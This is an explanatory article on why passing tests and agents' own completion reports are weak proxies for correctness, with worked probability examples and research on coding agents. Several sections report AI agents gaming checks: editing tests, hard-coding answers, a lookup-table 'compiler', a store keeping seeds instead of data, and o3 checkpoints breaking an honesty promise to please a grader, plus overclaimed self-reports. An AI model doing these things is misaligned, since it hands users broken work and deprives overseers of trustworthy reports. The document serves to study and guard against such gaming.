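# Test suites and agent self-reports as proxies for correctness

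## What a passing test shows and what it leaves unknown

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its behaviour with the intended behaviour. For most software, it is the main evidence that the program works, and it matters more now that AI agents write so much of the code. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands, read the results and try again. Instead of reading everything an agent produces, most people rely on signs that are quicker to check: the tests pass, a benchmark's grading script awards the point, or the agent writes that it has finished.

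These signs are only proxies for correctness, which concerns every input the program will ever receive, including inputs nobody has thought of. A test covers one input. Here, "checker" means any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a collection of tests, a grading script, a human reviewer or an AI judge. A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes work that is wrong, and a false rejection when it fails work that is right. False rejections tend to come to light because people complain when their good work fails. A false acceptance looks like success, so nobody has a reason to investigate it.

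### A leap-year function and its tests

Suppose a programmer writes a function to check whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The programmer forgets the exception and writes only `return year % 4 == 0`, which returns true for every year divisible by 4.

A *test* runs the program on an input and checks the result. For example, a test might call the function with 2024 and require the answer "true". The part that checks the result, here the comparison with "true", is the *test oracle*. A *test suite* is a collection of tests, such as 2023 (false), 2024 (true) and 2000 (true). The faulty function passes all three because 2000 is divisible by 400, so the missing exception doesn't change the answer for that year.

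*Code coverage* is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. These three tests execute the function's only line, so coverage is 100%, but the function still gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. Missing code doesn't lower coverage, because coverage counts only code that exists.

A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault, and a test "kills" the mutant by failing on it. Changing the 4 to a 5 makes the test for 2024 fail, so the suite kills that mutant. All three tests still pass if the 4 is changed to a 2. The programmer can learn from this surviving mutant that the suite needs a test for a year such as 2022, which is even but not a leap year.

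*Differential testing* means running two programs that should behave alike on the same input and examining any difference. If this function and a standard calendar library both receive the same ten thousand random years, they will disagree about 1900. Nobody has to write down the right answers beforehand. However, a disagreement shows only that at least one program is wrong, and a mistake common to both produces no disagreement.

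A *hidden test* is one whose source the programmer cannot see. For example, an examiner might keep the test for 1900 somewhere else and run it after the programmer has finished. In some experiments the programmer still learns which hidden tests fail, which partly reveals what those tests check.

The oracle is often the hardest of these things to obtain. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if it never accepts a wrong result and complete if it never rejects a right one, and they write that in general an oracle cannot be both. A weak oracle can miss a fault even when the input triggers it. If the test for 1900 checks only that the function returns without crashing, the test passes even though the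 faulty code ran and gave a wrong answer.

Anyone can look up whether a year is a leap year, but many programs have no reference that lists the correct outputs. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) concerns a service that applies rules to medical data and returns pass, fail, warning or not applied. Because the correct result for a randomly generated record is unclear, the paper considers several remedies, including differential testing against a reference implementation. People can also disagree about which answer is correct. Software engineering is partly a social process, according to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), and one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

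### Why an unmeasured defect looks like an absent one

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches (changes to existing code), and 60 of them are correct. The test suite passes all 60, but it also passes 12 of the 40 wrong ones (30%). Of the 72 patches that pass, 12 are wrong, or 16.7%.

The suite has cut the share of wrong patches from 40% to 16.7%, but how likely a passing patch is to be right depends as much on the patches being tested as on the suite. If a better agent gets 90 patches in 100 right, the same suite accepts 93, of which 3 are wrong, or about 3%. If a worse agent gets only 20 in 100 right, the suite accepts 44, of which 24 are wrong, or more than half.

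In general, let w be the share of wrong work before testing, a the probability that wrong work passes and b the probability that right work passes. The share of wrong work among everything the checker accepts is then

w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. A pass changes the probability only if a and b differ. Suppose 10 of the 100 patches write customers' passwords to a log file that no test reads. A patch with the leak is as likely to pass as a patch without it, so a and b are equal, they cancel, and the formula returns w. The share of leaking patches is 10% both before and after the tests.

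(In practice there may be a little indirect evidence. If careless authors make both visible and invisible mistakes, then a suite that catches the visible ones will remove some of the leaks along with them. How much it removes depends on how closely the two kinds of mistake go together, and the suite's own results give no hint of that.)

The suite's results don't show the 30% false-acceptance rate either, because 72 passes look the same whether 12 of those patches are wrong or none are. Finding the 12 requires examining accepted patches by some other means. Faults are also easier to detect in some code than in other code. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, use the word "testability" for the tendency of code to reveal existing faults during random testing. The leap-year function has rather low testability. It is wrong in only three years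 of each 400-year cycle, so a test of a hundred random years has a 47% chance of missing the fault.

### What a clean run of random tests supports

There is one situation in which a run of passes gives a definite number. Suppose a program fails on a fraction q of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that same use. Each test passes with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, all n pass with probability

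(1 − q)^n.

The tester has seen n passes and wants to know how large q could still be. The usual convention rules out any value of q that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest q that remains solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so nq is about 3 and

q ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is therefore below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that at least 95% of the bounds testers compute this way will lie above the true failure rate. The bound is only an upper limit, so a program that passes every test may still have faults. A program that fails once in a thousand uses will pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time. The leap-year function, which fails on 0.75% of random years, would pass them about one time in ten.

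Showing that a failure rate is small takes a very large number of tests. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that wanted to show that the software protecting a nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it had to shut the reactor down. That takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Every attempt must also be reported, because a system that is tested again and again will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate. For a failure rate below one in a million, *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) puts the number at 4.6 million runs without a failure.

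### Tests that do not resemble use

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions behind the bound as the safety standard IEC 61508 states them. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the tests must be independent of one another, and there must be an adequate way to detect any failure that occurs, which amounts to a perfect oracle.

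Their worked example shows how the bound changes when the distributions differ. A system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. One class received only six tests because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of real use. If it turns out to make up 10.2%, the bound rises to about 4%, forty times as high, even though the code and the test results are the same. This is because the failure rate within that class could be as high as 39% after only six passing tests, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

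Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that only 300 extra tests of the neglected class would have kept the bound down to about 0.22%. If a class has no tests at all, as with the password leak, it could fail every time, and the best available bound is then the share of real use that the class makes up.

Whether the fault in the leap-year function matters depends on the dates it is used for. A booking system that handles dates between 1901 and 2099 will never trigger the fault, but an archive of records from 1900 will trigger it constantly.

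Programmers write most test suites to check the cases that worry them, not to sample real use. This is the right approach for finding faults, but Hamlet and Taylor argue that it conflicts with measuring reliability, because inputs that are good at provoking failures are unusual and do not represent the program's daily work. Carefully sorting inputs into kinds does not make up for having few tests. They calculate that a passing suite with one test for each of 100 kinds of input supports only the claim that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 25. They are particularly suspicious when someone extends a suite until it reaches full coverage and it then shows no failures.

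Testing one input of each kind can miss faults because inputs of the same kind seldom all behave alike. For example, a leap-year function may pass a test for 2024 but fail for 1900, though both years are divisible by 4. To define kinds whose members all behave alike, programmers would already need to know where the faults were.

A suite of 300 awkward cases may well deserve more trust than 300 random draws, and so more than the 3/n rule implies. Hamlet and Taylor call such testing an essential part of software development and the only approach for rare catastrophic failures. But the rule cannot be used to calculate how much more trust the suite deserves, and 300 passing tests that a programmer chose do not establish a failure rate below 1%.

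Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, but no number of patients helps if nobody looked for the effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that a reader who sees the sentence "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

### Intent, requirements and the world outside the test

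So far "wrong" has meant "wrong answer", as if everybody agreed on the question. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, set out a framework that drops this assumption, and it is useful for sorting failures by their cause. It has five parts besides the program:

- the intent, which is what the people responsible actually want, and which has no authoritative written form;
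- the requirements, which are the part of the intent that somebody has written down;
- the real world in which the program will run;
- the assumed environment, meaning the inputs, machines, timing and failures that the testing takes into account;
- the checker, which compares the program with the requirements under the assumed environment.

A developer or agent changes the program until the checker accepts it, while the requirements, the assumed environment and the checker stay fixed. A pass can support the claim that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions. The program may still not do what users want in the world, because the requirements may misstate what they want, the real environment may differ from the assumed one, or the checker may accept a program that doesn't meet the requirements.

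The *evaluation gap* is open when the checker accepts work that breaks a stated requirement under conditions it was supposed to cover. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what the written requirements say. The *environment gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those met in use. (Krentsel and colleagues call this last one the "model gap", where "model" means a picture of the environment and has nothing to do with language models.)

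The forgotten century rule can fall into any of the three gaps. If the written requirements include the rule and the tests were supposed to cover all years, but nobody tested 1900, it is an evaluation gap. If the requirements themselves say "a year divisible by 4 is a leap year", the program meets them and the gap is in the requirements. If everybody assumed that the program would only handle dates after 1901, and then the archive bought it, it is an environment gap. The faulty line is the same in all three cases, but the repair is to add a test, correct the requirements, or correct the assumptions about use, respectively.

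Krentsel and colleagues hold that, in general, only the evaluation gap can be closed by technical means. Exhaustive testing can close it for a small enough program, such as their example of an adder for 8-bit numbers, which has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. For larger programs, a machine-checked proof can close it. The other two gaps stay open. People cannot list everything they want in advance, and often recognise a requirement only when a program violates it. Reasoning from a set of assumptions about the environment cannot reveal what those assumptions left out. The adder is an exception if the only requirement is a correct sum, but the two gaps would return if its power consumption or its behaviour at high temperature also mattered.

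The framework also separates a false acceptance from the harm it may do. An accepted program can contain a fault that real use never triggers. Conversely, a program may be correct when the checker accepts it and fail later because its environment has changed. Krentsel and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a GPU program that runs out of memory after a driver update.

Requirements can go unstated because they seem obvious. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, asked an agent for a data store with an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable version used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting its evaluation. Nobody had told the agent to leave some headroom, because any engineer would have done so. The evaluation caught this omission but missed another in the same project.

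### A data store that did not store the data

Jitskit, the system Liu and colleagues were building, uses AI agents to write key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is one of the simplest kinds of database. A client stores a value under a key and later uses that key to get the value back. Jitskit proposes a design, writes the code, checks it for correctness, measures its speed and starts again. Correctness is easy to define here, because a request for a key must return exactly the bytes the client last stored under it. Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because they thought such a simple check would leave an agent no room for fake improvements.

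On one workload from YCSB, a standard database benchmark, speed did not improve for about twelve rounds, then rose roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that answers read requests.

The benchmark uses a fixed calculation to produce each value from its key and a small seed (a starting number), instead of using real data. The agent's store kept a 16-byte seed for each key, discarded the value, and repeated the calculation whenever a client asked for it. The returned bytes were correct, so the correctness checks passed. Because the store held only seeds, the whole workload fitted in memory, which made it fast, but the store would have been useless with a real customer's data. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells this as an agent that "had stopped storing data", which is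 slightly too strong because the store kept the seeds, though it kept none of the values.

Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps here. The requirements did not include keeping arbitrary values supplied by clients. Few people would think to write that down, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they did not. The benchmark's values were also predictable, which real values need not be. Fixing one gap would not fix the other. Unpredictable test values would have defeated this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing, and another shortcut might have exploited the omission. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend both putting hidden randomness into the values, so that no program can reconstruct them, and testing what happens after a restart or when memory runs short, so that the store has to hold real data.

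Some of the remaining problems arose because the test was short. None of the generated stores reclaimed the space that old data occupied, because the benchmark ran for only 30 seconds, which was too short for the space to run out. Several would have hit a fixed limit and shut down some time after the benchmark ended, but all of these stores looked complete based on the tests.

### Defects that escape and defects that win

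*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes worse once it is used as a target. A data store's speed is a fair sign of good design as long as nobody is searching for ways to increase it. Once an agent tries many versions and keeps the fastest, it selects for anything that increases speed, including changes that have nothing to do with good design.

Scoring well on a checker through behaviour that defeats the checker's purpose is usually called *reward hacking*. A search that keeps whatever scores highly is enough to produce it, even without any intention to deceive.

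Krentsel and colleagues use the example of a race to explain how reward hacking differs from an ordinary missed bug. In a race, two parts of a program change the same data at once, and the outcome depends on timing. Programmers prevent races with locks, which make the parts take turns but slow the program somewhat. If a programmer forgets a lock and the tests don't catch the race, it is an ordinary missed bug. An agent could produce an identical program by removing the lock because the program then runs faster. If the tests lack the workload that would expose the race, this is reward hacking, since the program succeeds because of the defect.

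This difference affects how many defects to expect. As with the password leak, a pass is equally likely with or without an escaped defect, so it is no evidence either way. A defect that raises the score makes a pass more likely. Suppose that an agent tries 200 versions of a program, that 10 of them cheat, and that the checker accepts any version above a certain speed. All 10 cheating versions pass, along with 19 of the 190 honest ones, so cheating versions make up 5% of the candidates but 34% of those accepted. A pass is then evidence for the defect, and the reviewer was right to grow suspicious of a sixfold gain.

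Whether a design is a cheat can depend on facts outside the code. On another workload, a recorded trace from Meta, Jitskit produced a store that used each key directly as a position in a table, skipping the usual calculation that spreads keys out. This was fast and worked because the keys in that trace were closely packed whole numbers. With most other kinds of key, the store would have mixed up records and silently returned wrong data. Liu and colleagues treat this as a hack, so they scrambled the keys in a way the agent could not see. They add that if the customer's keys really are closely packed numbers, the same design is a legitimate specialisation, and the right response is to write that fact into the specification.

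Some defects fall between the two descriptions. One of the stores dropped a write whenever it had checked 64 places without finding a free one. Skipping the slow search saved time, and the tests did not cover the case, so the design gained slightly from the fault. Liu and colleagues doubt that richer testing will be enough for failures like this.

Definitions of "reward hacking" differ on whether it includes hard-coding the answers to tests. Krentsel and colleagues reserve the term for exploits of the requirement gap or the environment gap. Read strictly, this excludes a program that contains the answers to its tests, because such a program breaks a stated requirement under conditions the tests were meant to cover, which is an evaluation gap. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) count hard-coded test cases as a plain example of reward hacking in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark built to provoke it,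 and so do most people who use the term. The broader usage seems better, since the user is left with a worthless program in either case.

Hidden tests are the obvious defence against hard-coded answers, and they can reveal problems that visible tests miss. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on held-out tests of uses that the specification already implies. Strong and weak models alike come close to full marks on the visible tests but score lower on the held-out ones. The gap is smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest have one. Gabor and colleagues found held-out tests less useful. An AI judge that looked for cheating was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little to what it found. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks pose different tasks. A hidden test still covers only inputs that its author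 thought of, and it helps when the programmer did not think of them.

### The agent's own report

An agent that finishes a task usually writes a summary, reporting that it found the bug, fixed it, and ran the tests, which all passed. A user who merges the code because of that summary is using it as a checker. A test suite executes the program, so its outcome does not depend on what the author believes about the program, but a summary comes from the agent whose work is being checked. If the agent misread the task, the code and the summary will contain the same misreading.

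The earlier arithmetic also applies to agents' self-reports. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and reports success on all the correct ones and 95% of the wrong ones. A user who trusts the reports accepts 98 patches, of which 38 (39%) are wrong. If the user accepted every patch without reading the reports, 40% would be wrong. The reports are informative only if the agent is willing to say when a patch did not work.

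An agent's report can in principle contain information that no test suite has, because the agent itself took the shortcuts. The tests missed that the store dropped writes after 64 attempts, but the program's author had left a comment at that point in the code saying that the event "should be extremely rare". A candid report would have shown the user that comment.

Readers can check an agent's report against its transcript and the end state. The *transcript* records every command the agent ran and every result it received. The *end state* is the condition of the files, database or device after the agent stops. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as "I ran the full test suite" when the transcript contains no such command. A *false success* is a claim of completion that the end state contradicts, such as a claim to have corrected the leap-year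 function when the file still contains the old line. Either can occur without the other. An agent may write correct code without running the tests it mentions, or run all of them and still leave the wrong file in place.

Krentsel and colleagues accept that review by a second agent catches ordinary mistakes, but they judge a review's independence by its evidence and authority, not by whether a different agent did it. A reviewer with the same incomplete requirements, the same tests and the same description of the environment as the author can approve the same omission. Ten such reviewers may examine the code more thoroughly without learning anything new about what the customer wanted. A single reviewer who opens the file, queries the database or asks the customer has evidence to check the report against.

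## Selecting and training programs by their test results

Jitskit, which produced the data store that kept seeds instead of values, generates many programs, tests them and keeps whichever scores best. Researchers used this procedure long before language models could write useful code.

### Repair by deletion

GenProg, a tool from 2009, repairs bugs in C programs by imitating evolution. It starts with the faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that already pass. It makes variants of the program by deleting statements, or by inserting and swapping statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. Variants that pass more tests are more likely to survive and combine, and the search stops when one passes every test. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer, 2012) reported that GenProg had repaired 55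 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, for about $8 each.

Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard (2015) examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct repairs for only two of the 105 bugs. They call a patch "plausible" if the patched program gives the right output on every input in the test suite, and GenProg had plausible patches for just 18 bugs. The other 37 reported repairs were accepted because of errors in the testing scripts. For example, some scripts checked the program's exit code (the number it returns when it finishes, where 0 means success) but not its output.

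Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting functionality. Such patches can pass because a suite often has a test that triggers a feature's bug but none that checks that the feature works. Suppose an image viewer crashes on files with an unusual header. A patch that deletes the code for reading such headers stops the crash and passes every test, but people still can't open those files. Some of the patches also introduced security vulnerabilities.

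Qi et al. then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces a branch to go one way, or makes a function return early. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for three, since deleting code is occasionally the right fix. Kali therefore did at least as well as GenProg, even though it can't write new code. This made GenProg's passing patches very weak evidence that it could repair programs.

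### Sampling until the tests pass

Language models write much better candidates than GenProg did, but people often select among them in the same way, by running the tests and asking the model for another solution if any test fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how much such retries can improve a weak model's results. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with small test suites, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the fuller tests to judge whether those solutions were correct.

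One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to a whole number, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution sorted number words such as "three" and "one" correctly but dropped any repeated words.

The limit on retries follows from a short calculation. Suppose each try has probability p of producing a right solution that passes, and probability f of producing a wrong solution that passes. With probability 1 − p − f the solution fails and the model tries again. To return a right solution on try k, the model must fail k − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability (1 − p − f)^(k − 1)·p. Adding these up over n tries gives

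p/(p + f) · (1 − (1 − p − f)^n).

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches p/(p + f). If p is 0.30 and f is 0.10, one try gives a right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer 10% of the time and no answer 60% of the time. With five tries, these figures become 69%, 23% and 8%. With unlimited tries, the model always returns an answer, but it is right only 75% of the time. On every try, an accepted answer is three times as likely to be right as wrong, so raising the accuracy limit above 75% requires better tests or a better model.

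With ordinary tests, false rejections lower the limit as well as requiring more tries. If the suite in the example also rejected half of the right solutions, p would fall to 0.15 and the limit to 60%. With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, f is zero and a false rejection only requires another try.

A weak model therefore can't always catch up with a strong one by trying more often. If a stronger model's first answers are right 80% of the time, it beats the 75% limit without running any tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, even with infinitely many tries. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were also more likely to fail the fuller ones. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks,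 fewer than 90% of accepted solutions were right.

### Why later successes deserve less trust

In the calculation above, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones stays the same from one try to the next, but it rises over successive tries if the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks with p = 0.80 and f = 0.01, and 100 hard ones with p = 0.02 and f = 0.08. The table gives the expected totals if the model keeps trying each task until a solution passes.

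| Tries allowed per task | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 9.0 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 99.0 | 16.4 | 14.2% |
| 3 | 103.5 | 22.9 | 18.1% |
| 5 | 106.9 | 34.0 | 24.1% |
| 10 | 111.8 | 53.3 | 32.3% |
| No limit | 118.8 | 81.2 | 40.6% |

The first try settles most of the easy tasks, leaving 19 easy and 90 hard ones. After that, the model works mostly on hard tasks, where it is four times as likely to produce a wrong solution that passes the tests as a right one. By the third try, the newly accepted solutions include more wrong ones (6.5) than right ones (4.5).

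Retries still help in that they never reduce the number of right solutions, but whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. In this example, if a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two tries. If the harm is four times the good, the second try does more harm than good. If it is more than about nine times the good, it is better not to use the model at all.

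Stroebl and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on real solutions. They drew 200 solutions per HumanEval task and counted a right answer as +1 and a wrong accepted answer as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a loss of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models, even with no penalty for computing time. They also fitted a simple model with easy and hard tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, for which about a quarter of wrong solutions passed the original tests. In that fit, the best number was at most three, and at a loss of 10 it was zero for almost every language model they examined. For the Code Llama and Command families, however, the share of wrong answers rose slowly, so many more tries were worthwhile when the loss for a wrong answer was small.

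### What the follow-up confirmed and refined

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends this work to more models, tasks and checkers. It proves a more general form of the formula for repeated tries, which also covers choosing at random among several accepted answers. It confirms that accuracy levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right.

Real tasks also vary in difficulty about as much as those in the example. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

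Iyengar also confirmed that a model's accuracy is closely related to how often its wrong answers pass. On HumanEval, about 1.5% of wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. These are percentages of wrong answers, not of accepted answers, so they are consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted answers are less reliable. Suppose a strong model gets 90 answers in 100 right and 31% of its 10 wrong ones pass. About 3% of its accepted answers are then wrong. If a weak model gets only 10 in 100 right and 1.5% of its 90 wrong ones pass, about 12% of its accepted answers are wrong. An error rate measured for a test suite on an older model therefore can't be applied to a newer one.

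This refinement applies to pass/fail tests. Other checkers give a score, and the user sets the threshold for passing. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 such checkers. When both models had the same threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's on 16 of the 19 checkers. When he set each model's threshold so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true on only 9, which is about what chance would produce.

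Adding checkers doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgements helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. A strict checker can also do harm when there is no other attempt to fall back on. For an agent that made one attempt at each of 492 software bugs, filtering its patches through an AI judge cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches.

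### Revising a program against visible tests

Coding agents usually revise a program based on which tests it failed, which is more effective than drawing independent samples. This helps them fix real mistakes, but also helps them find programs that pass the tests without being correct.

*SpecBench* contains a clear example from a task to write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run). At one point the search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it produced a program that only looked up each input in a 2,900-line table and printed the stored output. The agent had filled the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept it and discarded the genuine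 compiler because its instructions were to compare versions only by their visible scores.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed all the visible tests, which covered one feature each, but only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined features in one query. Showing the agents tests of combined features reduced the gap between visible and held-out scores from 35 to 9 percentage points for the SQL task, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

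Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured a larger difference on a harder kind of task. They asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that repairs bugs. The builder received a written requirement and two example cases, and could submit versions to see their scores on those cases. An AI judge then graded the finished agent on six unseen cases, using criteria taken from the requirement.

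Eleven of the 50 attempts to build a new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 attempts, so choosing an agent for its high visible score would not have improved average performance on the unseen cases.

Not all of this difference comes from fitting the examples. Wang and colleagues chose unseen cases that covered parts of the requirement missing from the examples, and many of the delivered agents crashed or ran out of time. But they also found direct evidence of fitting in one of the eleven, which had its two visible cases hard-coded. On another kind of task, improving an existing agent, a builder using DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote keyword-triggered instructions for the visible task categories. This raised the agent's score by 59.4 points on visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on unseen ones.

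The examples were still useful. In a small experiment on PDF translation, agents built without examples scored 0 on the unseen cases, while those built with two examples averaged 34. Four examples did not improve the score further. A builder needs some tests to get a program working at all, but a high score on them may be very weak evidence that the program meets the rest of the requirement.

### Tests that only a wrong program can pass

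It is usually difficult to tell whether a program passes because it is correct or because the agent has found a way around the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that required a different result. No program that follows the description can pass either version, so any program that passes must have violated the description.

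They made 103 such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that both the original correct patch and an empty patch failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description.

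GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The models committed far fewer violations on the simpler puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off ones. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were released in August 2025, more than a year ago.

The Claude models mostly passed by editing the test, which was the most obvious way. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. One test required a value to equal two different strings at once, so GPT-5 wrote a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string. Other programs checked for the test's exact input, or counted their calls and returned a different answer on the second one.

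Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one. Letting it stop and ask for human help cut its pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the conflicting tasks almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing the tests, but the other tricks still worked.

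These rates describe what agents do when the tests and the instructions conflict, which happens in ordinary work whenever a test is out of date or wrong. They don't measure how often agents cheat on tasks they can solve honestly. AI judges that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the violations on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One judge missed a case in which the agent had explained its change as "backward compatibility", although the change contradicted the task.

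### When training rewards the grader's approval

Test results can also be used to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is often a test suite. A search can select a single incorrect program that happens to pass the tests, but training may give the model a general habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying it.

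Ordinary results can't reveal this habit. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and a model that follows the grader write the same code and get the same score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style that the grader prefers in its own set of documents, the model is following the grader.

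The documents have to state both parties' preferences. When early versions described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everybody else shared it, so the researchers couldn't tell whom the model was following. They also tested the final method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

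They then applied it to checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. This training run included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations. In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were reversed. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

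Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that had learned reward hacking. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version by 86. They tested mainly coding, and models may behave differently in other settings. But the results suggest that weak tests in training can cause harm beyond letting individual incorrect programs pass.

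Better tests can improve the selection of patches. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained an agent that writes both patches and the tests for choosing among them. Before training, the agent wrote at least one correct patch among its eight attempts for 46.7% of bugs but selected a correct one for only 33.5%. The training rewarded the agent for correct patches and for tests that failed on patches known to be wrong, including mutants of its own patch. The training also penalized accepting a wrong patch more than rejecting a right one. Afterwards, the agent wrote at least one correct patch for 60.7% of bugs and selected a correct one for 50.5%.

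"Correct" here means that a patch passes the benchmark's own tests, so this training can't teach an agent to avoid defects those tests miss. A test that kills every mutant it is run against could also miss others. If a fixed test kills M randomly drawn mutants, the share of such mutants that would survive it is below about 3/M at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for a clean run of random tests. That bound doesn't hold if the agent revised its test to catch those mutants, as the training allowed.

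### When a warning sign becomes a target

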